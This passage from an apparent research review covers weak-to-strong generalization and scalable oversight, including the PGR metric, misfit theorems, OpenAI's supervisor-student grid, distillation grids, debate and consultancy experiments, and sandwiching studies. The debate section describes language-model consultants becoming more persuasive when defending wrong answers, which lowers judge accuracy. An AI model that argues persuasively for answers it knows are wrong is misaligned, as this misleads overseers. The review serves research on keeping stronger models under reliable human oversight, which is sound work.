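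Errors in the supervisor's and ceiling model's scores can create a false trend. If a supervisor happens to score too high on the test, the measured gap and PGR both go down. If the ceiling model happens to score too high, the measured gap goes up and PGR goes down. PGR can therefore appear to rise or fall with the gap by chance alone, especially among pairs with narrow gaps.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment with DeepSeek-MATH in which the supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%, a difference of only 8.2 points. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels produced a student that scored 16.8%, for a PGR of 66%. The best of twenty variants of the paper's two-stage method scored 21.8%, for a PGR of 127%. Seven of the twenty variants had a PGR above 100%, so the ceiling model's score was not an upper limit. All the scores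 are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be on a test of 500 questions. If the test was that long, the best student answered only 11 more questions correctly than the ceiling model, and each additional correct answer raised PGR by 2.4 percentage points. The highest of twenty scores also tends to be inflated by luck.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong et al., 2025) uses a second ratio alongside PGR, called the outperforming ratio. It divides the excess error (the part a perfect model would avoid) of a strong model trained on a small set of correct labels by the excess error of the student trained on weak labels. If the ratio is below 1, the developer would do better to train the strong model on the few correct labels and skip the weak supervisor. The ratio does not include the supervisor's score, so a narrow gap cannot inflate it. But it does not measure how much better the student is than its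 supervisor, and reporting the underlying scores is still the simplest safeguard.

### Misfit: a student that cannot copy every mistake

Training pushes a student to imitate its supervisor, so it is not obvious why the student should ever do better. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as the misfit, which is the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels after training.

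In their setup, each model has a fixed representation of the data, learned in pretraining, and training on the task only chooses a function to put on top of it. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The labels are numbers, and the error is the average squared difference.
- The set of functions available to the student is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear functions on top of a frozen network satisfy this condition.
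- The true answer is one of the functions available to the student.
- The student finds the function in its set that fits the supervisor's labels best over all possible data, rather than over a limited sample.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor. It states that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's squared error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

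The proof is geometric. The supervisor is a point that may lie outside the student's set, and the student ends up at the nearest point inside it. The truth is also in the set. Because the set is convex, the student could move straight toward the truth and stay inside the set. This would not bring it closer to the supervisor, since it is already at the nearest point. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth.

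A student that can reproduce all its supervisor's labels has a misfit of zero, and the theorem does not guarantee it any gain. If a student can represent the true answer but cannot reproduce some of the labels, those labels must be mistakes. Model size and the capability gap do not appear in the theorem, so they matter only if a more capable student is more likely to be able to represent the true answer.

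In a second theorem, Charikar and colleagues relax two of the assumptions. If the student's best function has a squared error of ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. If the student sees only n labels, the bound loosens by terms that shrink with the fourth root of n, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels.

A supervisor sweep also tested the idea on real data, with the task of predicting physical properties of molecules. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were much smaller two-layer networks of varying width. The gain closely tracked the misfit, and on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error correctly picked out the best of eight trained students. But the inequality did not hold. All eight students had errors between 0.04 and 0.17 above the maximum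 it allows, which is possible because the assumptions of the first theorem were not exactly true. Supervisor size also did not perfectly predict student quality, since a supervisor of width 24 produced a better student than one of width 64.

Misfit is a warning sign when the student cannot represent the true answer. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in simulations, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy compared with its supervisor. They got a similar pattern without swapping when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the 2-layer supervisor learned a better representation than the 8-layer student, although a researcher who knew only the number of layers would have called the pair weak-to-strong.

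Most experiments in the labelling setting use classification, which the squared-error theorem does not cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a broad family of error measures that includes the cross-entropy loss normally used for classification. For sets that are not convex, its bound applies to students that average k strong models and has an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

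### A gain without a gap

A student can also beat a supervisor with the same architecture and training method. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each of p input values by a coefficient and adding up the results. The supervisor learns its coefficients from n correct but noisy labels, where n is smaller than p. Many lists of coefficients fit so few examples perfectly, and the supervisor uses the one whose coefficients are smallest overall. The student follows the same rule but learns from m new inputs that the supervisor has labelled.

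If m is at least p, the student recovers the supervisor's coefficients exactly and gains nothing. If m is smaller, the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's solution that lies along the directions of the m inputs it has seen. When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the student tends to keep more of the solution in the directions with the most variation. The part it loses contains both useful signal and the supervisor's noise, and if it loses enough noise relative to signal, it becomes more accurate than its supervisor. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and noise in the same proportion and cannot gain under this training rule.

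The number of labels acts as a bottleneck, and the best number depends on the data. Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated the process with 400 input values and a supervisor trained on 200 examples. In one setting, the student was worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, until the two became identical at 400. In a setting with more noise and inputs that varied mostly in a few directions, the student was better with one or two labels, worse with about 3 to 29, and better again with more.

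Neither model in these simulations was designed to be stronger than the other, so a positive gain does not prove that a student has crossed a capability gap. PGR would also break down here. If the supervisor learned from 200 noisy correct labels and the student from 200 of the supervisor's labels, a ceiling model trained on 200 noisy correct labels would on average do exactly as well as the supervisor, and the denominator of PGR would be zero. A useful control in experiments with language models is to have a supervisor train a student of its own size and kind. If that student also gains, the capability gap cannot explain all of the gain in the other pairs.

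Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also prove that a student can gain by correcting a badly trained supervisor. They study ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep a model from fitting noise, with linear models and inputs that vary equally in all directions. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, the student can never beat the supervisor. If the penalty was too small, a student with more examples than input dimensions can beat the supervisor by applying a modest penalty of its own. A student with fewer examples than input dimensions can do so only under an additional condition and with a penalty inside a certain range. How much a student gains may thus depend on how well the experimenters trained the supervisor, which is a reason to tune every supervisor in a sweep with the same care.

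Moniri and Hassani also analyze a case closer to what people usually hope for from weak-to-strong generalization. The task has an easy part, specific to that task, and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels, so it ends up knowing both. In this case the student has a real advantage over the supervisor, which comes from pretraining.

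### When the student's size matters

Size does matter in the second half of Zeinalpour and Najafi's work. Instead of the input itself, the supervisor and student each receive their own set of features, which are random mixtures of the input values. The student's width is its number of features. The supervisor has unlimited noise-free data, so its only weakness is having too few features. The student can beat the supervisor only if it has more features, though extra width does not guarantee a gain.

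One of the cases they simulated has 400 input values, of which 20 matter for the answer, a supervisor with 16 features, and a student that learns from 200 labels. By their formulas, a student with 24 features or fewer cannot beat the supervisor. Students with about 26 to 94 features beat it, and students with about 95 to 430 features do worse than it. Above about 430 features, students beat the supervisor again, because the 200 labels have become the bottleneck that filters out its errors and additional features then only help.

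Varying only student size in this model could easily mislead a researcher. With the same supervisor and number of labels, students of 50, 300 and 800 features would show a gain, then a loss, then a gain. If the researcher tested only the first two, it would look as if oversight fails as the gap widens. The exact widths have no practical meaning, because the model is linear and far simpler than a language model, but the algebra of S, W and G does not require the effect of student size to run in one direction.

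In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove a result for two neural networks that clearly differ in ability. The task is to sort inputs into two classes, where each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor is linear and can do no better than guess on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer nonlinear network, and some setting of its parameters classifies every input correctly.

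Whether the student makes use of that advantage depends on how much data it has and how long it trains. When labels are scarce, the student can memorize the noise in its examples and still classify new inputs almost as well as possible, but below a certain number of labels the memorized noise ruins its performance. When labels are abundant, the student reaches near-zero error on new inputs early in training, before it has fitted all the supervisor's labels. In experiments, Oh and colleagues found that training it further, until it reproduced those labels, brought its error back to about the supervisor's level. Two teams with the same student, supervisor and labels could therefore report nearly the largest possible gain or almost none, depending on when they stopped training.

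## Every supervisor size with every student size: the original weak-to-strong experiments

A grid that pairs every supervisor size with every student size can separate the effects of the two sizes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large grid in the labelling setting in December 2023. The study is now dated, because its largest student was GPT-4 and OpenAI has since released GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. But it introduced the procedure and the PGR measure, and later work still starts from its results.

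### Models, tasks and training

All the models were base models, which had only been pretrained. They came from a single GPT-4-like series, in which the largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues call some of them "GPT-2-level" or "3.5-level", but, according to a footnote, the real GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not among them. In the common summary "GPT-2 supervised GPT-4", "GPT-2" therefore means a small model of roughly GPT-2's ability.

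The grid covered three kinds of task:

- **Language tasks.** These were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each one into yes/no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so that guessing scores 50%. Students trained for two passes through the data and stopped early if their match with the supervisor's labels on held-out examples got worse.
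- **Chess puzzles.** The model reads the moves that led to a position and has to produce the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000, and the test had 5,000. Students trained for five passes with no early stopping.
- **Reward modelling.** The model reads a conversation and two possible replies and predicts which reply a person preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT's own reward models. Students trained for one pass with no early stopping.

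The reward modelling task measures only how well the student predicts preferences. Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant against the resulting reward models, which is the next step in RLHF.

While developing their methods, the researchers checked results against correct labels many times. To limit the risk of overfitting the methods to those labels, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end.

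### Reading the grid by student and by supervisor

Burns and colleagues first trained students on the weak labels with no special method, which they call naive fine-tuning. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pair, but the effect of size on performance gap recovered (PGR) varied by task.

| Task | Larger student, same supervisor | Larger supervisor, same student | Typical PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
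| Language tasks (median of 22) | PGR rises | PGR rises | Above 20% even for very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | PGR falls | PGR rises | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps |
| Reward modelling | Low throughout | Low throughout | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

On language tasks, PGR rose with both student size and supervisor size, so it can't depend on the gap alone. A larger student widens the gap and a larger supervisor narrows it, so if only the gap mattered, the two changes would move PGR in opposite directions. They did so on chess, which fits a pure gap effect but also fits separate effects of the student and the supervisor.

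Burns and colleagues do not always separate the two ways the gap can grow. In explaining why one of their methods failed on language tasks, they write that PGR on those tasks rose or stayed about the same as the gap grew. That is true when the student gets larger, but their own results show PGR falling when the supervisor gets smaller.

On chess, the accuracy of students with weak supervisors levelled off as the students grew, while the strong ceiling kept rising. The falling PGR means that larger students left more of their ability unused. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the models already knew some chess before fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR does not capture this loss because its zero point is the supervisor's score, so a student can have a positive PGR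 and still have lost ability through training.

The reward modelling result matters most for current practice because RLHF depends on reward models. Students recovered little of the performance gap on this task, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Their evidence comes from one proprietary dataset, and they list the difference between the language and reward modelling results as unexplained.

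### The confidence loss

Naive training penalizes the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, even when the student is right. The auxiliary confidence loss, the method that worked best on language tasks, also rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. The quantity that training minimizes is

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor) + α · CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's predicted probabilities move away from a target. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α sets how much that answer counts.

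The formula amounts to training the student on a blend of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a 70% probability and the student leans toward no. With α at 0, the target of 0.70 pushes the student toward yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, and the student becomes more confident in no. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, and hurts if it is usually wrong.

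Two details keep the method from simply reinforcing the student's initial predictions. The weight α starts at zero and increases over the first 20% of training, so the student learns from the supervisor first. The cutoff between yes and no also moves so that half of the examples in each batch count as yes. This keeps the student from drifting toward the same answer for every example, but it requires knowing how common each answer is and is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

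For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than naive training. It also helped little, or did some harm, when the gap between supervisor and student was small and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

The researchers set the maximum α, the method's main setting, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Some of the method's advantage with the largest students may therefore come from the higher α rather than from their size.

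The starting figure also depends on the pair. In the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when trained naively on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The widest pair starts from about 25%, and the smallest supervisor was presumably weaker than the GPT-2-level one. The improvement can therefore be quoted as "from half to 80%" or "from a quarter to 80%", depending on which pair is used.

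### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Bootstrapping replaces one wide capability gap between supervisor and student with several narrower ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used three rounds, with two intermediate models. In the chess experiments, each round had a new set of 50,000 puzzles.

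An invented example shows why this could help. A supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three increasingly large students would solve 40%, 60% and 80% with correct labels. If the largest student learns directly from the supervisor and has a PGR of 0.1, it solves 26%. If each step of the chain has a PGR of 0.4, the scores are:

1. Smallest student: 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%
2. Middle student: 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%
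3. Largest student: 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8) = 56.5%

The example is optimistic, because a PGR of 0.4 applies to narrow gaps and the gaps widen along the chain. The middle student learns from a model that scores 28% but would score 40% if trained on correct labels.

On chess, bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising where it had levelled off under naive training. In preliminary experiments, it gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. The results from naive training explain this difference fairly well. Small steps help where PGR is high for narrow gaps and low for wide ones, and of the three tasks, only chess showed that pattern as student size increased.

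### Which method wins depends on the pair

Each of the three tasks had a different best method. Generative fine-tuning worked best for reward modelling. In this method, the student first trains to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without seeing which reply people preferred. This makes the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model before it trains on the weak labels. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training.

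The order of the methods also changed within the language tasks:

| Condition | What helped or failed to help |
|---|---|
| Small supervisor, large student | The confidence loss was far better than naive training |
| Smaller students | Naive training was slightly better than the confidence loss |
| Labels about 60% accurate | Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped |
| Labels about 70% to 80% accurate | Keeping only the most confident labels stopped helping |
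| Largest students, labels placed in the prompt | Five labelled examples with no training did as well as naive fine-tuning or better |
| Smaller students, labels placed in the prompt | Five labelled examples with no training did poorly |

Label filtering also stopped helping on chess at about the same accuracy. How much it helps depends mostly on how good the supervisor is, while the benefit of prompting depends mostly on the student.

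Comparing methods on a single supervisor-student pair shows only which method is best for that pair. The confidence loss slightly hurts performance with a small student but improves it greatly when a tiny supervisor trains GPT-4. A laboratory could not find the best method for a superhuman student by testing, because measuring PGR requires correct labels. It would have to predict the best method from trends across the grid, and some of those trends reverse between tasks.

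### Which supervisor mistakes the students copied

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. After naive training, agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions.

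Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its training labels, and the students were trained to fit them. The finding agrees with the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, in which a student gains by being unable to reproduce its supervisor's errors. It may also partly explain why PGR on language tasks rose with student size.

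On chess, agreement also fell as students got larger, but so did PGR. The form of the questions may partly explain this. On a yes/no question, a student that rejects a wrong label must be right. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's mistake and make a different one.

The kind of mistake in the labels mattered as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as a weak model's but had errors in different places, either at random or on the longest or shortest questions. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so students could largely ignore them and often kept improving throughout training. Students quickly learned the errors that followed question length. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are, and a plot of results against supervisor accuracy does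 not show this difference.

The hardest questions matter most for overseeing a system more capable than its supervisor, and human supervisors will probably make most of their mistakes on hard questions. To study the effect of difficulty separately from label errors, the researchers trained students on correct labels for easy chess puzzles only, with a cutoff between 800 and 1300 on the lichess.org rating scale. The students improved on the test as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

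### Overfitting within a single pass through the data

The students here overfit by learning the general pattern of their supervisor's mistakes, whereas overfitting normally means memorizing training examples. The students' kind of overfitting can happen before they have seen any example twice.

In reward modelling, students usually kept improving throughout training when the gap was small. When it was large, they often improved at first and then got worse well before the end of the first pass through the data. To measure how much performance this lost, the researchers "cheated" by using the correct test labels to choose the best stopping point. This raised PGR by around 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks, compared with the end of training. On the language tasks, PGR was also 10 points higher than when the supervisor's labels determined when to stop. Picking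 the best moment on a noisy test exaggerates these gains slightly.

For large capability gaps, cheating gave about 15 points more than honest stopping under naive training, but only about 5 points more with the confidence loss.

The three tasks are harder to compare because the language students stopped early and the chess and reward modelling students did not. Since the damage from long training grows with the gap, some of the decline in PGR for larger chess students could come from five uninterrupted passes through the data. Measuring how much would require chess runs with early stopping.

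Training on weak labels also made the correct answers easier to read from the students' internal activations. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on these activations, using correct labels, and tested them on a subset of the language tasks. Probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on students first trained on weak labels, while models fully fine-tuned on correct labels averaged 82%. The weakly trained students' own answers were less accurate than the probes on their activations.

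### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues give imitation saliency and pretraining leakage as the two reasons their results could be too optimistic about human supervisors.

Imitation saliency is the possibility that future systems will copy human mistakes more easily. In the grid, larger students were worse than smaller ones at copying their supervisors, but that trend could reverse with human supervisors.

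In an extreme test of imitation, the researchers made copying trivial by ending every question with a sentence giving the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 under naive training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. No real student would see the supervisor's answer next to each question, but the test removed nearly all of the best method's benefit without changing the size of either model. The grid's numbers therefore depend on how hard the supervisor is to imitate.

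Pretraining leakage means that the students had already seen, during pretraining, human answers to tasks like those in the test. The weak labels may only have drawn out what a student had learned from those answers.

An experiment with images avoids this problem. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each DINO model.

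| Student | Supervisor (AlexNet) | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat the supervisor on a task they had not seen in pretraining, so leakage cannot explain the whole effect. The stronger student gained more accuracy but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was 11 points higher. Two students are too few to show a trend, and sorting photographs into familiar categories is well within human ability.

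### What a single family leaves untested

Every supervisor and student in the main grid came from one model series. Architecture and pretraining data therefore stay constant, which makes it easier to measure the effect of size, but the grid doesn't test pairs that differ in either.

The experiments with artificial errors suggest that model family could matter. If students respond very differently to equally accurate labels with different mistakes, a supervisor from another family could be much better or much worse than an equally accurate one from the student's own family. Two models from one family might share blind spots, in which case the student cannot correct the supervisor where both are wrong, or their similar training might make the supervisor's mistakes easier for the student to predict. The single-family grid cannot separate these possibilities. The AlexNet experiment crosses families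 but has no matching same-family pair for comparison. OpenAI did not release the models, and replications with open models often mix families, so they address a different question.

Burns and colleagues describe an alignment plan that assumes the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. As an example, they suggest that supervisors might need to bridge a gap of at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute. The grid contains wider gaps, but another limit is that none of its models is more capable than GPT-4. No pair has a supervisor as capable as a human expert and a student well above one.

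### Later grids

Searches up to October 2026 found no similar grid for models from 2025 or 2026 that pairs many supervisors with many students trained only on weak labels. Several newer studies cover parts of such a grid.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied supervisors that label unfamiliar kinds of data, such as product reviews by new reviewers or photographs from a different camera. They also tried several student sizes as a check. In the language experiments, the supervisor was GPT-2 itself. The table gives the average PGR across their text classification tasks.

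| Student | Naive training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16.7% | 15.1% |

PGR rose with student size in both families, as it did on OpenAI's language tasks. The confidence loss never beat naive training here, even for the larger students, although it was ahead in all four of the study's image pairs and clearly ahead in three. Bootstrapping also didn't match the pattern in the chess results. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the first supervisor on Amazon reviews, it about matched naive training for a 7B student (67.8% accuracy against 67.7%) and did worse for a 14B student (70.0% against 71.0%). These results support the view that the ranking of methods varies from pair to pair.

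The PGR figures are unreliable where the supervisor and the ceiling model perform almost equally well, because PGR divides by the gap between them. On some of these tasks that gap was less than two points. One method that combines several supervisors had an average PGR of −337% for the smallest Qwen student.

The most complete recent grid covers distillation, a related procedure. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained Llama-style models of four sizes on 50 billion tokens each and used every size to teach every other. During pretraining, the student learned partly from real text and partly from the teacher's next-token predictions. Its baseline was a model of the same size that learned from real text alone, which corresponds to the strong ceiling in the labelling setting. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on 15 benchmarks from that baseline.

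| Supervisor | Student 0.7B | Student 1.7B | Student 3.8B | Student 8.0B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | +1.3% | +0.7% | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| 1.7B | +2.1% | +1.5% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| 3.8B | +2.7% | +3.4% | +2.8% | +1.8% |
| 8.0B | +1.9% | +3.2% | +3.0% | +3.1% |

With the smallest supervisor, the benefit shrank steadily as the student grew and became slightly negative for the largest student. The benefit did not decline this way with the 8.0B supervisor. Supervisors the same size as their students helped at every size, so some of the gain does not depend on a gap between them.

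On these benchmarks, the evidence that a smaller supervisor helps is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Five of the six weak-to-strong cells show a change of less than 1% in either direction, and Lu and Liu report the best of six mixing-weight settings for each measure, which tends to favour small positive results. The gains were clearer in predicting text from sources outside the training data, where the 8.0B student improved by 1.4% to 4.8% with smaller supervisors. On text like its training data, the same student got worse with every smaller supervisor.

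Lu and Liu also varied a teacher's size and training separately. They paired one 1.7B student with 24 teachers, covering four sizes and six amounts of training data. The best benchmark results came from the largest teacher after 30 billion tokens and from a 1.7B teacher after 300 billion, each with a gain of 4.3%. The gain from the largest teacher fell to 2.8% at 300 billion tokens, even though the extra training had made it a better model, a decline that a grid varying only parameter count would miss.

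Two other studies report effects of the capability gap from a handful of pairs. One of them, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), used models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It found that a 7B student improved more with a 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one, and took this as evidence that small gaps are better. Since the student was the same in both pairs, the extra improvement could equally come from the supervisor being better. The paper also found more improvement when a 3B model supervised a 7B student than when a 1.5B model supervised a 3B student, and attributes this to the larger student. The supervisor was larger too, and the size ratio was nearly the same, so this comparison mainly shows the effect of making both models larger.

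*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses "capability gap" to mean the gap between two teacher models, rather than between supervisor and student. An 8B student learns from the difference between the predictions of two smaller teachers, and the experiment varies only the weaker teacher. The student's average accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by 6.0 points with the wider gap (4B and 0.6B teachers) and by 4.7 points with the narrower one (4B and 1.7B).

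Burns and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could extrapolate such results across many orders of magnitude. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyzes a version of that question in a simple mathematical model, where a scaling law gives the rate at which error falls as training data increase. If the supervisor is tuned as well as possible, no student can achieve a faster rate. If the supervisor is badly tuned and its errors come mainly from noise in its training sample, a student with the right size and penalty on large coefficients always can. If the errors come mainly from systematic bias, a student can do so only in some settings. Student size and penalty are separate choices in this model, so a grid that varies size under one training recipe could miss an improvement that another recipe would produce.

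## Changing only the student

A student sweep measures a + c, the effect of a more capable student plus the effect of the wider gap. It shows how one supervisor performs with students in the tested range. If results get worse as the students become more capable, the sweep cannot show whether a better supervisor would restore them, because every run uses the same supervisor.

Experimenters can strengthen a student by choosing a larger or better-trained model, or by having the same model search harder for an answer that its supervisor will rate highly. These two methods may affect oversight differently.

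### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues took their questions from science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Only the debaters could read the stories, and they could quote from them. A tool marked every quote that matched the text, so the judge knew which were genuine. The wrong answer to each question was the most tempting one available.

The researchers built 20 debaters of differing strength from four language models. In best-of-N sampling, a debater writes N versions of each argument, and a preference model picks the version it rates most persuasive. In critique and refinement, another model writes several critiques of a draft, the preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the main judge, and it had no access to the story in either role.

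A tournament gave each debater an Elo rating based on how often the judge sided with it. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the researchers checked the judge's rulings against the correct answers.

Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' rating. In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When a debater debates a copy of itself, general skill cancels out, leaving only the advantage of defending the correct answer. By the Elo formula, a 200-point advantage corresponds to 76% judge accuracy.

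In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Part of this decline follows from how win rate and accuracy are calculated. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when it defends the correct answer and 50% when it defends the wrong one. Its win rate and the judge's accuracy are both 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. If extra search raises the consultant's two figures to 95% and 80%, its win rate rises to 87.5% and the judge's accuracy falls to 57.5%, the average of 95% and 20%. If a consultant wins 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy can be at most 70%. Debate has no such limit, because whenever one debater wins, the other loses.

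Search helped the consultants more when they were defending wrong answers, and the arithmetic does not explain why. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so search could improve the arguments for wrong answers more.

### What made these students stronger

The judge in these experiments lacked information rather than ability. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, judged a debate between two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a less capable model, without having read the story. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotes, so they probably helped the judge mainly by passing on more of the story. That might not help a judge that already has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning, which Khan and colleagues list as a limitation.

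The sweep also varies debater strength in several ways. The choice of language model had the largest effect on a debater's rating, but the models came from different developers, so training and model family changed along with capability. The rest of the variation came from search, which helps a model pick its best argument without teaching it anything new. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from search levelled off beyond 16 versions per argument.

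Much of the search was also tailored to one particular judge. When the researchers replaced the preference model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate and the link between debater strength and accuracy weakened. Accuracy still rose with debater strength when other models judged the same debates, so the trend does not depend entirely on a match between the preference model and the judge.

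### Why human studies vary the student

Researchers can't scale up human supervisors as they can models, so they mainly vary the student. They can also select the supervisors, train them or pool their votes, and selection and pooling can have large effects. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Pooling several of these judges' rulings on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. An experiment that varies the student under human judges therefore has to keep recruitment, training and pooling the same for every student.

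The main human experiment used only the strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. It covered 47 questions and collected 953 rulings.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy in debate.

Khan and colleagues did change the student in a smaller experiment, in which human judges made 519 rulings on debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 sampling and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16. The language-model judges had rated these debaters at 79 and −60, against 141 for the strongest one. Human judges were less accurate with the weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%.

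This supports the trend found with model judges, but the comparison covers only three debaters. The two weaker debaters also produced similar results with people, although the rating gap between them (139 points) was more than twice the gap between the best two (62 points). Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models find different things persuasive. Ratings from model judges may therefore be a poor guide to how hard a student is for people to oversee. The questions also differed between experiments, because a person who has already judged a question cannot judge it afresh.

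The judges' mistakes are consistent with the sweep. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those cases the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly. A better debater could have prevented some of these mistakes. In consultancy the judges were wrong 22% of the time, most often (74% of errors) because they could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

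### Sandwiching: people, a model and experts

Sandwiching is an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Non-experts, standing in for future supervisors, then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only evaluate the result at the end.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Ten participants, five per task, could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model before choosing an answer. One task was MMLU, a set of exam questions on specialized subjects. The other was QuALITY, the reading test that Khan and colleagues later used. Participants had a five-minute limit on its stories, which are about 5,000 words long and normally take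 15 to 30 minutes to read. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one participant per task from the results because these two had scored far above the others, and above the model, when working alone.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
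| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

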